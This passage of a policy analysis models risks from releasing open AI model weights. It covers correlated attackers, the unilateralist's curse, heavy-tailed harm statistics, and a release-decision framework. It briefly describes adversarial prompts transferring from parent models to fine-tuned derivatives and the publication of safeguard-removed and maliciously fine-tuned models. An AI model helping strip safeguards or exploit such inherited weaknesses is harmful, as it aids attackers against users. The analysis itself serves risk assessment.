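Here $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between pairs of actors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. In the example with ten groups, about a tenth of all pairs belong to the same group, so $\bar{\phi}$ is about 0.1 and the formula gives ten. Even an average correlation of 0.01 would make 1,000 people equivalent to only 91 independent ones. The formula describes how uncertain the total is. The chance of at least one event also depends on the pattern of the correlations, so an analyst can't calculate it by replacing *N* with $n_{\text{eff}}$.

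Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Judging sentences is very different from attacking a computer, so the 2.2 figure doesn't carry over to attackers, but it shows that models from different companies can be far from independent.

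### How sharing separates skill from intention

Suppose that 10,000 people have downloaded a model. One in 100 is malicious, and one in 20 has the skill to turn the model into a dangerous derivative. If malice and skill are unrelated and everyone has to do the work alone, the number of dangerous people is

$$10{,}000 \times 1\% \times 5\% = 5$$

If one of the 500 skilled people publishes a dangerous derivative, even without malicious intent, the malicious people no longer need that skill, and up to 100 of them could become dangerous. This is why Tse and colleagues emphasize the interaction between skilled and unskilled actors so heavily.

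The number of dangerous people is below 100 if some of the malicious people can't run the model or lack other skills that the attack needs. Suppose that half of them can run it, and that one in ten of those has the other skills. Publication then makes five people dangerous. Without publication, an average of 0.5 people would have been dangerous, assuming that everyone who can modify the model can also run it. Publication therefore multiplies the number by 10 instead of 20.

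After publication, it also matters much less whether malicious people tend to be good with models. Without publication, plausible assumptions about this can change the number of dangerous people sixteenfold, but after publication the limit is 100 under any of them. An analyst who knows little about how malice and skill are related can therefore estimate the number more confidently after publication.

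AI can supply some of the other skills too. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience, using two free AI models, took six hours to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. One success doesn't show how many other beginners would have failed, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack. But if such help becomes common, the one-in-ten figure above will rise, and so will the danger from derivatives already published.

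### The unilateralist's curse

Whether somebody publishes a dangerous derivative depends on the most willing person among those who could. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this kind of decision in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume that each of several people can take an action that affects everybody, and wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error. An action that does more harm than good still happens if the most optimistic person overestimates its value by enough.

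Let the true value be $V^*$, which is negative for a harmful action, and let $F(x)$ be the chance that a person's error is below *x*. A person wrongly approves of the action if the error is larger than $-V^*$. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

This is the at-least-one formula again, with $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$. In one of the paper's examples, the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, a measure of their typical size. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people would is about 50%.

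The same calculation works for the 500 skilled modifiers. Suppose publishing the derivative would be clearly harmful, by three standard deviations. Each modifier would misjudge it only about once in 740 cases, but there is still a 49% chance that at least one of the 500 publishes it, usually when nearly all the others think it unwise. The real chance could be higher because some modifiers want attention or money, and the model only covers people who mean well.

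The chance that at least one person publishes the derivative matters more here than the expected number of publications, because publications after the first add little. That chance depends heavily on how correlated the modifiers' opinions are. If the 500 modifiers belonged to ten circles whose members always agreed, it would fall from 49% to 1.3%. If a popular but mistaken argument instead convinced most modifiers that the derivative was harmless, somebody would almost certainly publish it. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are independent and as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic.

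"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that people who can each act alone become more cautious as the number of others who could act grows. In one example, the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but one of four people should do so only if it is above one standard deviation. People could also vote, or imagine how a vote would turn out. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety guidelines. Modifiers would find this harder, since many are anonymous and few know how many others could make the same derivative.

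The main objection is that history seems to favour people who act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that it is not at all clear more conformity would have improved the past. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

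The objection concerns how often the majority is right about which actions are harmful. It doesn't affect the formula, which applies only to actions that are in fact harmful. The majority could easily be too cautious about a small model with its safeguards removed, and more than 1,000 accounts have published such models anyway. The majority is much less likely to be wrong about a derivative trained on specialist data to help with biological weapons. The curse matters most for such derivatives, provided nobody has published an equivalent.

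### Failures inherited from a common parent

Derivatives also resemble each other because they come from the same parent model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, compare many organisations' reliance on one algorithm to farmers' reliance on one crop, which a single shock can ruin. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the possibility that models adapted from a common parent would fail in the same way.

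Later studies have found that many weaknesses pass from parent to derivative. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) took inputs that fooled a parent model on Hugging Face and tried them on its derivatives, where an average of 78.57% still worked. These models only sorted text into categories, so the figure may differ for chatbots. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites similar evidence for language models: hostile prompts designed for a pretrained model work better on its derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models do. It adds that weaknesses spread only from parent to derivative, because a derivative starts from its parent's weights but doesn't change them.

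Some inherited faults are in the model's file rather than its behaviour. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) covers 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, many because loading the file could run hidden code. Modifiers had fine-tuned 419 derivatives from flagged models. One text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads had 24 derivatives, but only some kept its unsafe file format, so a flagged parent doesn't prove that a derivative is unsafe.

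Habits of reasoning are harder to remove by fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two datasets and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for whichever option sounds more certain. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its pretrained parent. The two gave the same favourite answer in 62% of cases where the bias was deepest and 21% where it was shallowest. Two modifiers can therefore train the same model on different data and still produce derivatives that make many of the same mistakes.

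A common parent is neither necessary nor sufficient for models to fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found, to its authors' surprise, that building on the same parent did not always make outcomes more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions and found strong correlations between the errors of models from different developers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Sharing an architecture raised the rate by about eight percentage points, so most of the agreement had other causes. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

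Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of the applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms had chosen independently, that share would have been only 0.3%, although some of the applicants whom every firm rejected may have been unsuitable.

High correlations can also arise between the errors of models that reach their forecasts independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each error is the difference between a forecast and what happened, so a surprising event makes all three wrong in the same direction.

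Inherited failures can reduce risk for a while. If every derivative of a popular model gives bad advice about a step an attack requires, every attacker who relies on one will fail, and the lack of successful attacks will look reassuring. If somebody later publishes a corrected derivative, that obstacle disappears for all the attackers at once. Inherited failures also expose ordinary users, since a criminal who finds a weakness in a popular parent model can try it on thousands of products built on it.

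### Could AI make attacks more varied?

Much automated hacking today is repetitive. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, tries the same trick everywhere. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (WEIS 2026), Lohn points out that when worms attack a given target, typically either all of them succeed or all fail, and asks what would happen if AI agents were creative enough to make every attempt different.

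In the simplest version of the model, an attempt has to get past *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *q*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts gets through is

$$L = 1 - (1 - q^n)^N$$

Suppose a small business has three defences, each of which fails 43% of the time. A single attempt has an 8% chance of getting through all three. A hundred identical attempts also have an 8% chance, because if one fails they all do. If the hundred attempts are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

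Lohn concludes, however, that small improvements in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential growth in independent attacks. With ten defences of the same quality, five independent attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of producing a success. If the number of attempts rose to a million, 15 more defences would keep the chance that low.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once an attacker has beaten a defence, it stays broken for that attacker. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take an average of 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, and repairs everything after noticing one, the chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%. This calculation assumes that attackers don't share what they learn with each other, because defenders might be listening.

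These results are more reassuring for a bank than for a small business, which can't easily add 15 defences. They also hold only if the defences fail independently. If several security products contain the same faulty component, one flaw may defeat them all, and buying another product with that component will add little protection.

Lohn calls the models simplifications and doesn't test whether AI makes attempts independent. The best evidence comes from people who use AI to look for software flaws, and it is mixed. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the company Echo gave the same code to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. Together they found 121 potential flaws, of which 100 appeared in only one model's results and one appeared in all three. This suggests that attackers with different models would try different things.

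The number of shared findings can understate how similar two methods are. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared an AI system with a conventional program that searches for flaws by generating huge numbers of test inputs. The overlap was 25% among the flaws that Google's teams reported with these tools over six months, but about 60% in experiments that tested whether each method could have found the flaws the other had found.

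People who use the same tools also report the same flaws. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, described independent groups using language models to find the same flaw before the software's developers had announced it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes duplicate reports about the program curl to several people running the same tools. Duplicates alone are weak evidence of dependence, though. If 20 people each picked one of 100 flaws at random, there would be an 87% chance that at least two picked the same one.

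How alike modifiers act may depend as much on how they use a model as on which model they use. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that more than 70 language models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the evidence doesn't establish this, partly because answers to the same question look alike even when they express different ideas. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers involved a river, but many rarer comparisons also appeared, and changing the prompt made answers more varied. Attackers who accept a model's first suggestion would therefore tend to act alike, while those who ask for alternatives could get more variety from the same weights.

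### Data that would reveal the dependence

The easiest way to learn more about this dependence is to give the same hacking puzzles to 20 derivatives of one parent and to 20 models with different parents, record which puzzles each one solves, and calculate the average correlation between models' results within each set. The puzzles should be of similar difficulty, because even independent models will all fail a puzzle that is too hard. Asking several people to attempt the puzzles with the same model would show how much variety users add.

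To account properly for the dependence between modifiers, a researcher has to know which models are related. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* notes that this is optional and that nobody verifies what they enter. Testing the models themselves for signs of shared ancestry would be more reliable.

Records of real attacks would be better evidence, provided they included failed attacks and identified the model. If attackers act independently and the underlying rate is steady, the variance of the yearly count (a measure of how much it fluctuates) should roughly equal its average. In the example with 1,000 people, the average is one event a year whether they are independent or belong to ten groups, but the variance is about 1 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

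This test is practical only for common crimes such as fraud and attempted break-ins. Investigators would have to allow for other causes of sudden increases, such as holidays or a newly discovered software flaw. The test would be most informative just after somebody publishes a popular derivative. If many attackers who had been failing at the same step all began to succeed, while those using other models did not, investigators could estimate how many of the newly successful attackers had depended on the same file.

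## When a few events account for most of the harm

Even when attackers act independently, a single event can cause most of a year's harm. When that happens, an estimate of the worst event covers most of the total, so the worst-actor and population framings give similar answers. In other cases, the worst event is a negligible share of the total. Which case applies depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger.

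### Heavy tails and the single big jump

Fraud losses have a heavy tail, which means a few extreme values can make up most of the total. If two strangers have lost $2 million to fraud between them, one of them probably lost nearly all of it. Body weight has a light tail, which means extreme values are too rare to affect a total much, so two strangers who weigh 250 kilograms between them are probably both heavy.

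The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest harm is $x_{\min}$, the chance that a harm *X* is larger than *x* is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Harms above ten times a given size are 100 times as rare as harms above that size when α is 2, but only ten times as rare when α is 1. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average recorded harm tends to keep rising as records accumulate.

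Let $S_n$ be the sum of *n* harms and $M_n$ the largest of them. For heavy-tailed harms and a very large total *y*,

$$P(S_n > y) \approx P(M_n > y)$$

When the total harm is extraordinarily high, the most likely cause is one enormous harm, a result known as the principle of the single big jump. This version of the principle requires the harms to be independent and to come from the same subexponential distribution, a class that includes the Pareto and the lognormal (Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary, 2005, *The principle of a single big jump*). Harms that share a cause, such as a popular derivative, violate the independence condition unless the analyst counts them as one event.

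Suppose that 1,000 frauds a year each cost at least $1,000, and that α is 1.5. The average fraud then costs $3,000, and the average year costs $3 million. About one year in 1,000 will cost more than $13 million, nearly always because a single fraud cost $10 million or more while the other 999 cost about $3 million in total. *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009) proves that in such cases, when the total is extreme, only the largest term is unusual. This result describes extreme years, whereas in a typical year the largest fraud costs about $130,000, or 4% to 5% of the total.

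### The largest of 1,000 harms

In a Pareto distribution with a finite mean, the top fraction *P* of harms accounts for $P^{\,1-1/\alpha}$ of the total. The largest of *n* harms is roughly the top 1/*n*, so its share should be about $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$. The full calculation adds only a small correction:

$$\frac{E[M_n]}{E[S_n]} \approx \Gamma\!\left(2-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

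Here *E* means the expected value, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For any α above 1, the correction is between 0.88 and 1. For exponentially distributed harms, a standard light-tailed case, the ratio is about $(\ln n + 0.58)/n$. The table shows the results for 1,000 independent harms and the top 1%'s share in a very large population.

| Distribution of harms | Expected largest harm as a share of the expected total | Share of the top 1% |
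|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.7% | 6% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 3% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 9% | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 51% | 66% |

The middle column gives the ratio of expectations, which is the average largest harm divided by the average total. In a typical year the largest harm's share is lower, and at α = 1.1 it is much lower. If the smallest harm is again $1,000, the largest of 1,000 harms averages $5.6 million at that α and the total averages $11 million. The ratio is 51% because rare years with a very large loss raise both averages. In half of all years the largest harm is below $745,000. When it is exactly $745,000, the total is about $6 million, so the share is 12%. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) cites a proof that the ratio of expectations approaches the average share as *n* grows, if α is above 1. When α is only just above 1, a thousand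 harms are far too few for the two to be close.

Expected harm is still the right figure for deciding on a release, but someone who compares it with last year's record will probably see a typical year and conclude that the forecast was too high.

### Terrorist attacks

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyzes a database of attacks from 1968 to mid-2006. The 9,101 deadly attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The attack on New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all deaths in these attacks.

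The study reports an exponent of 2.38 for death tolls. This exponent describes how quickly the frequency of each exact toll falls as tolls rise. It is one higher than the tail index, so α is about 1.38. Using 2.38 as α would make terrorism look much less heavy-tailed than it is. With an α of 1.38 and 9,101 attacks, the formula above also gives 7%. The match is partly luck, because the Pareto curve fits only the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. On the fitted curve, those 6% of attacks caused about 60% of the deaths.

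The tail varies with the place and the weapon. For deaths and injuries together, α was about 1.0 in industrialised countries and 1.5 elsewhere. The sarin attack in Tokyo caused 96% of the casualties in 19 chemical and biological attacks. Clauset and colleagues warn that the database's figure of about 5,000 casualties for that attack is too high. If the true figure were 1,000, the attack would still account for 84% of the total. But 19 attacks are very few for estimating a tail.

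The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest event, so they may not follow the same pattern as other attacks. To test this, Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, removed the New York attack from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks and fitted several curves to the rest. They then calculated the chance of at least one attack of that size between 1968 and 2007. It was 11% with a lognormal tail and 30% to 35% with a Pareto tail, and the 90% intervals together ran from 6% to 67%. An attack of that size was therefore not extremely unlikely, although we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

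In a published *Discussion* of the paper, Schoenberg (2013) suggested that the attack might be an outlier after all if the data follow a Pareto curve that tapers off at the top, as some earthquake records do. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended the plain Pareto because it was the only candidate with a published explanation of how terrorism could produce it, and because more flexible curves can fit noise. They conceded that there is no clear statistical way to choose between tail models that disagree. An analyst should therefore report results for several curves, since the choice of curve alone can change the estimated chance of a catastrophe threefold.

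### Cybercrime losses

Cybercrime has an even heavier tail, but some of the evidence for it is poor. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how loss estimates can depend on one or two people's answers. If a survey of 1,000 people scales their losses up to a population of 200 million, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers out of nearly 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total.

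A mean loss far above the median is a simple sign that losses are concentrated. In one set of complaints to American authorities, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575. In a Pareto distribution with the same ratio of mean to median, the top 1% of victims would bear 78% of the losses. However, nobody had verified most of the answers in these surveys, so some of the apparent concentration may come from people who exaggerate. These errors don't cancel out, because a false answer can add millions to a total but can't take a loss below zero. When people answer honestly, surveys tend to err the other way, because a small sample will usually miss the victims with the largest losses.

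Insurance claims are better evidence because insurers have a reason to check them. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 incidents with several victims each in claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured the size of each incident by its number of victims, weighted for how many claims the data included each year. Incidents ten times as large were 5.5 times as rare, so α is about 0.74. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that found an α of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses.

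When α is below 1, the largest event accounts for a substantial share of the total no matter how many events there are. Nguyen cites the result that the total then averages $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the largest event, or nearly four times at α = 0.74. The insurance result is uncertain because a lognormal curve, which has a finite mean, fitted the claims about as well. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate that an incident 100 times the size of the largest in their data would happen about once in 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

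### Which framing comes closer to the total

The worst-actor framing best approximates the total when α is near or below 1. On these figures, α is in that range for cyber incidents with many victims and perhaps for chemical and biological attacks. The same may be true of epidemics, which would explain why Righetti's estimate of expected deaths depends so heavily on the few largest outbreaks. But Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, found that curves without a Pareto tail could fit the historical death tolls equally well.

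Conventional terrorism falls in between. The worst attack accounts for only 7% of the deaths. An analyst who considered only the attacks with at least 12 deaths would ignore 94% of attacks but still count more than half of the deaths.

An estimate based on the worst actor probably misses nearly all the harm from image abuse. The harm to each victim can be severe, but it has limits, and the total is large because there are many victims. The supply of model variants is also spread across many accounts. The most prolific account that Hawkins and colleagues found had published only 2.8% of the "Celebrity" variants. Testing what the most skilled abuser could do with an image model would reveal little, because an unskilled one can already do much the same.

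Even where the tail is heavy, the number of people who try affects the chance of a catastrophe. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 in the decade from 2012. Assuming a Pareto tail, they put it at 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% with 2,000 and 94% with 10,000. If small and large attacks come from the same process, anything that makes ordinary attacks more common also makes an extreme one more likely. To estimate the worst event of the decade, an analyst therefore also needs to estimate how many people will try.

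### Do past events describe new kinds of attack?

All these tail indices come from attacks carried out without modified AI models. A curve fitted to attacks with bombs and guns may not describe attacks with an engineered virus, and a new tool may change both the number of attacks and the shape of the tail.

The record may also mislead because it mostly describes one kind of attacker. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides attackers into those who want money and those who want to destroy the financial system. Thieves cause most incidents. But if one attack in 1,000 is a successful act of destruction, those attacks account for all of the worst 0.1% of losses, whatever the thieves do. This follows almost directly from the paper's assumption that no theft can cost as much as a successful act of destruction. The assumption is reasonable for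 a payment system, and it means that more data on theft would not correct the bias. An analyst should estimate the risk from the two groups separately, as with profit-seeking and ideological attackers.

Past data are still useful for checking forecasts. Clauset and colleagues found heavy tails for every type of weapon they examined, including knives, so a forecast that AI-assisted attacks will have a lighter tail than ordinary terrorism needs a reason.

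### Physical limits

Real harms always have a finite mean, even if the fitted curve has an infinite one, because an attack cannot kill more people than are alive and a theft cannot take more money than exists. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) puts the largest possible breach at tens of billions of records and finds that a Pareto curve with that cut-off fits large hacks well. People can also limit the harm by reacting. Henderson and colleagues note that as the NotPetya attack spread, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers.

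How much a limit on harm changes the average depends on α. At 1.38, the value for terrorism, capping harm at 1,000 times the smallest lowers the average by only 7%. At 0.74, the average depends mainly on the cap, and raising a high cap tenfold nearly doubles it, so an analyst who relies on a physical limit has to state what it is. Even with a high limit, the average of past events can be too low. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, capped war deaths at the world's population and still found that the true mean was considerably higher than the average of recorded wars.

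### The worst event may not come from the worst actor

The most expensive cyber event of 2020 to 2024 in the list that Henderson and colleagues used was a faulty product update by the security company CrowdStrike. It cost about $1.7 billion and involved no attacker. Clauset and Woodard report that the Pareto pattern in terrorism appears regardless of an organisation's size, age or experience.

Numbers can outweigh skill. Suppose that ten experts and 10,000 novices each carry out one attack. Both groups' harms follow a Pareto distribution with α at 1.38, but an expert's typical attack does ten times as much damage. The chance that a group causes the largest harm is proportional to its size multiplied by its typical damage raised to the power α:

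$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 1^{1.38}}{10{,}000 \times 1^{1.38} + 10 \times 10^{1.38}} \approx 98\%$$

The worst attack almost certainly comes from a novice. The experts would have an even chance of causing it only if their typical attack were about 150 times as damaging as a novice's.

This result assumes there is no limit to the harm a novice can cause. In practice, many novices can't cause a catastrophe however lucky they are, because they can't complete a necessary step. If the limit for novices is low enough, experts cause every extreme event, and the worst-actor framing is right to focus on them. A released model that helps novices with the missing step could raise that limit.

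## Deciding whether and how to release weights

A developer also has to weigh the estimated harm from a release against what people would lose if the weights stayed private. Tse and colleagues group the benefits of open weights into outside scrutiny, research, wider use, and a broader spread of power. For example, when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because the guardrails on leading American models kept them from helping (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

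Analysts should measure the benefits and harms of releasing weights against the same baseline. If they count only the risk that a release adds beyond that of hosting the model, they should count only the benefits that hosting can't provide, such as working offline or studying the model's internals. Most ordinary uses wouldn't count, because hosting already makes them possible.

The worst-actor and population framings lead to different decisions only in some cases. In the three hypothetical cases below, a model's ceiling is the most harm that the most capable plausible attacker could do with it.

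### A high ceiling and very few willing attackers

Suppose a model would help a skilled person start an epidemic. Ten million people have the education and money to try, and on average one of them does so each year. Releasing the weights raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.1% to 1%, and a success kills a million people on average. The release would cause an average of 9,000 more deaths a year. Medical researchers who need the weights would use them to save 5,000 lives a year.

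Under the worst-actor framing, the developer would withhold the weights as soon as tests showed that the model could help this much. The developer would need good evidence about the model but none about the number of attackers. If nobody in fact wanted to start an epidemic, withholding the weights would be a mistake, and 5,000 more people would die each year until the developer released them.

The population framing requires an attempt rate, here 0.1 per million people per year. Righetti's main rates could be ten times too high or too low, and the same uncertainty here would put expected deaths anywhere from 900 to 90,000 a year. The analyst only needs to know whether the rate is above 0.056 per million, where deaths equal lives saved, but that threshold is well inside the uncertainty range of 0.01 to 1 per million.

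Averaging over the uncertainty can lead both framings to the same decision. Suppose the analyst gives the lowest rate a 60% chance, the middle one 30% and the highest 10%. The release would probably prevent more deaths than it caused, but the expected number it caused would be about 12,000 a year, more than twice the number it prevented. The developer should therefore withhold the weights under this framing too.

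But if the analyst gave the highest rate a 2% chance instead of 10%, and the lowest a 68% chance, the expected toll would fall to about 5,100, almost equal to the benefit. The decision would depend on a difference no survey could detect. Researchers would have to follow ten million people for a year to expect to see even one attempt at the middle rate.

When the estimates are this close, the developer should consider which mistake it could correct. Waiting a year would lead to at most 5,000 deaths, while a mistaken release could lead to 90,000 deaths a year with no way to stop them. Waiting makes sense if the year is likely to bring useful evidence or better defences, such as a laboratory trial or a new vaccine, because otherwise the developer will be just as uncertain a year later.

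### A low ceiling and very many willing attackers

Suppose a developer has built an image editor that can make a clothed person in a photograph appear nude. Two million people would use it, and 1% of them would each misuse it against three people a year, or 60,000 victims a year in total. Misusers would have harmed a third of these victims with existing tools anyway, so the release adds 40,000 a year.

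After a worst-actor test, the developer would probably release this model, because nothing in the test would come close to a catastrophe. Releasing it would be a mistake even though the test was accurate.

The population estimate is also much easier to make here. The share of people with harmful intentions is 100,000 times as high as in the epidemic example, so a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 100 who misuse the model. Within a week, decoy applications like those of Bouchaud and Semenzin can record what people ask for. If the estimate is too low, victims' complaints will reveal the error within months, which is too late for this release but soon enough to inform the next. If it is too high, the developer will have denied a tool to 1.98 million harmless users, but most of them could use a hosted editor that refuses harmful requests.

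### A ceiling no higher than that of existing models

If an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available, both the worst-actor framing and the population framing seem to favour release, since the marginal risk looks close to zero. The worst-actor framing requires comparing what the two models can do, and the population framing requires evidence about who would use the new model but not the old one.

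The second comparison can change the answer. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use the existing model, and the new one needs a tenth of the hardware, so 3,000 can run it. If each newcomer commits as much fraud as each existing user, fraud triples even though the maximum capability hasn't changed.

Developers can also get the first comparison wrong, because models with equal test scores can have different ceilings. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. GLM-5.3, announced two months later, scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two models share a base model and every gain came from further training. A team with Z.ai's data and computing power could therefore get much more capability from that base than GLM-5.2 showed. Before concluding that two models have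 the same ceiling, a developer should give both the same further training.

If releasing a model adds no risk because people can already do everything with an older one, the benefits of releasing it are limited too. The release may still offer a lower price, better support for some languages, or less dependence on one supplier.

### Objections to both framings

Worst-case reasoning can justify forbidding almost anything. An attacker with enough skill and money could do serious harm with a chemistry textbook, yet nobody proposes withdrawing such textbooks. The developer can address this problem by specifying the attacker, as nuclear regulators do. Worst-case reasoning is also hard to disprove, because whenever a test team fails to make a model dangerous, a critic can reply that a better team would have succeeded. To address this, the developer should also state before the test which result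 would permit release.

Analysts can use population reasoning to justify almost any release decision. An analyst who wants a lower risk estimate can assume a tenth as many attackers, and for catastrophic attacks nobody has the data to refute that assumption. Analysts can reduce this problem by publishing the attempt rate at which the decision would change, so that readers can focus on whether the real rate is higher or lower. This won't settle the question when plausible rates fall on both sides of that threshold, as in the epidemic example.

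### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues, who draw on both framings, judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment**: where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- **Threat source**: who or what could cause harm, including accidents as well as attackers.
- **Enabling capability**: what a well-resourced modifier could get out of the weights.
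- **Societal resilience**: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk the release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. Because release widens the first two dimensions, Tse and colleagues want open-weight models to have a lower capability limit than hosted ones.

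The framework has no formula for combining the dimensions and calls for a "holistic judgment", so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It also makes the conclusion depend on how resilient the society receiving the model is. That approach suits a product sold in one country better than published weights, which reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

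The judgement places each model in one of three zones:

- **Green**: the developer publishes the weights. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable for the original and for likely derivatives, including safeguard-removed models and those that have undergone malicious fine-tuning.
- **Yellow**: the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, because the risk is tolerable only with further protection.
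- **Red**: the developer suspends the release until it has reassessed the model. If a published model turns out to belong here, other organisations have to limit the damage.

The handling of yellow-zone models differs most from the usual practice for closed models. Developers can't use identity checks and filters to manage moderate risks once the weights are public, so a yellow-zone model has to stay at least partly closed.

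To place a model, the developer simulates the most damaging modifications and also considers the range of derivatives that people might make. Tse and colleagues give much more detailed guidance on the simulations. They list techniques for measuring worst-case capability and for comparing a model with existing ones, but none for estimating how many people would make or use each kind of derivative. A developer who followed the framework would therefore have good evidence for the worst-actor framing but would have to guess about the wider range of derivatives.

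How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. This approach saves effort in the third hard case, but it would also allow an easily misused image editor to be released with little scrutiny.

### From a tolerable harm to a capability limit

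*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts the numerical step the framework leaves out. It starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this among ten types of attack and makes an assumption about how much AI would increase the number of attempts and the success rate for each type. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model behind Project Glasswing, it estimates $67.9 billion a year in added harm if the developer hosts the model for the general public.

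The paper then multiplies this figure by an exposure factor for each way of providing access.

| Access | Exposure relative to public hosting | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public hosting | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public hosting with stronger filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

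For the tolerable level, the paper borrows $1 billion from a Californian law, although the law applies that figure to a single incident rather than to a year's total. The highest permissible exposure is then

$$s_{\max} = \frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{\$67.9\text{ billion}} \approx 1.5\%$$

of that under public hosting. Open weights, at 200%, exceed the limit about 136-fold. Even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime, they would add $27 billion a year.

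The authors chose the exposure factors and most other inputs themselves and call them illustrative. They also set the benefit to defenders at zero. About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders offset three-quarters of that harm, the total for public hosting would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above the limit.

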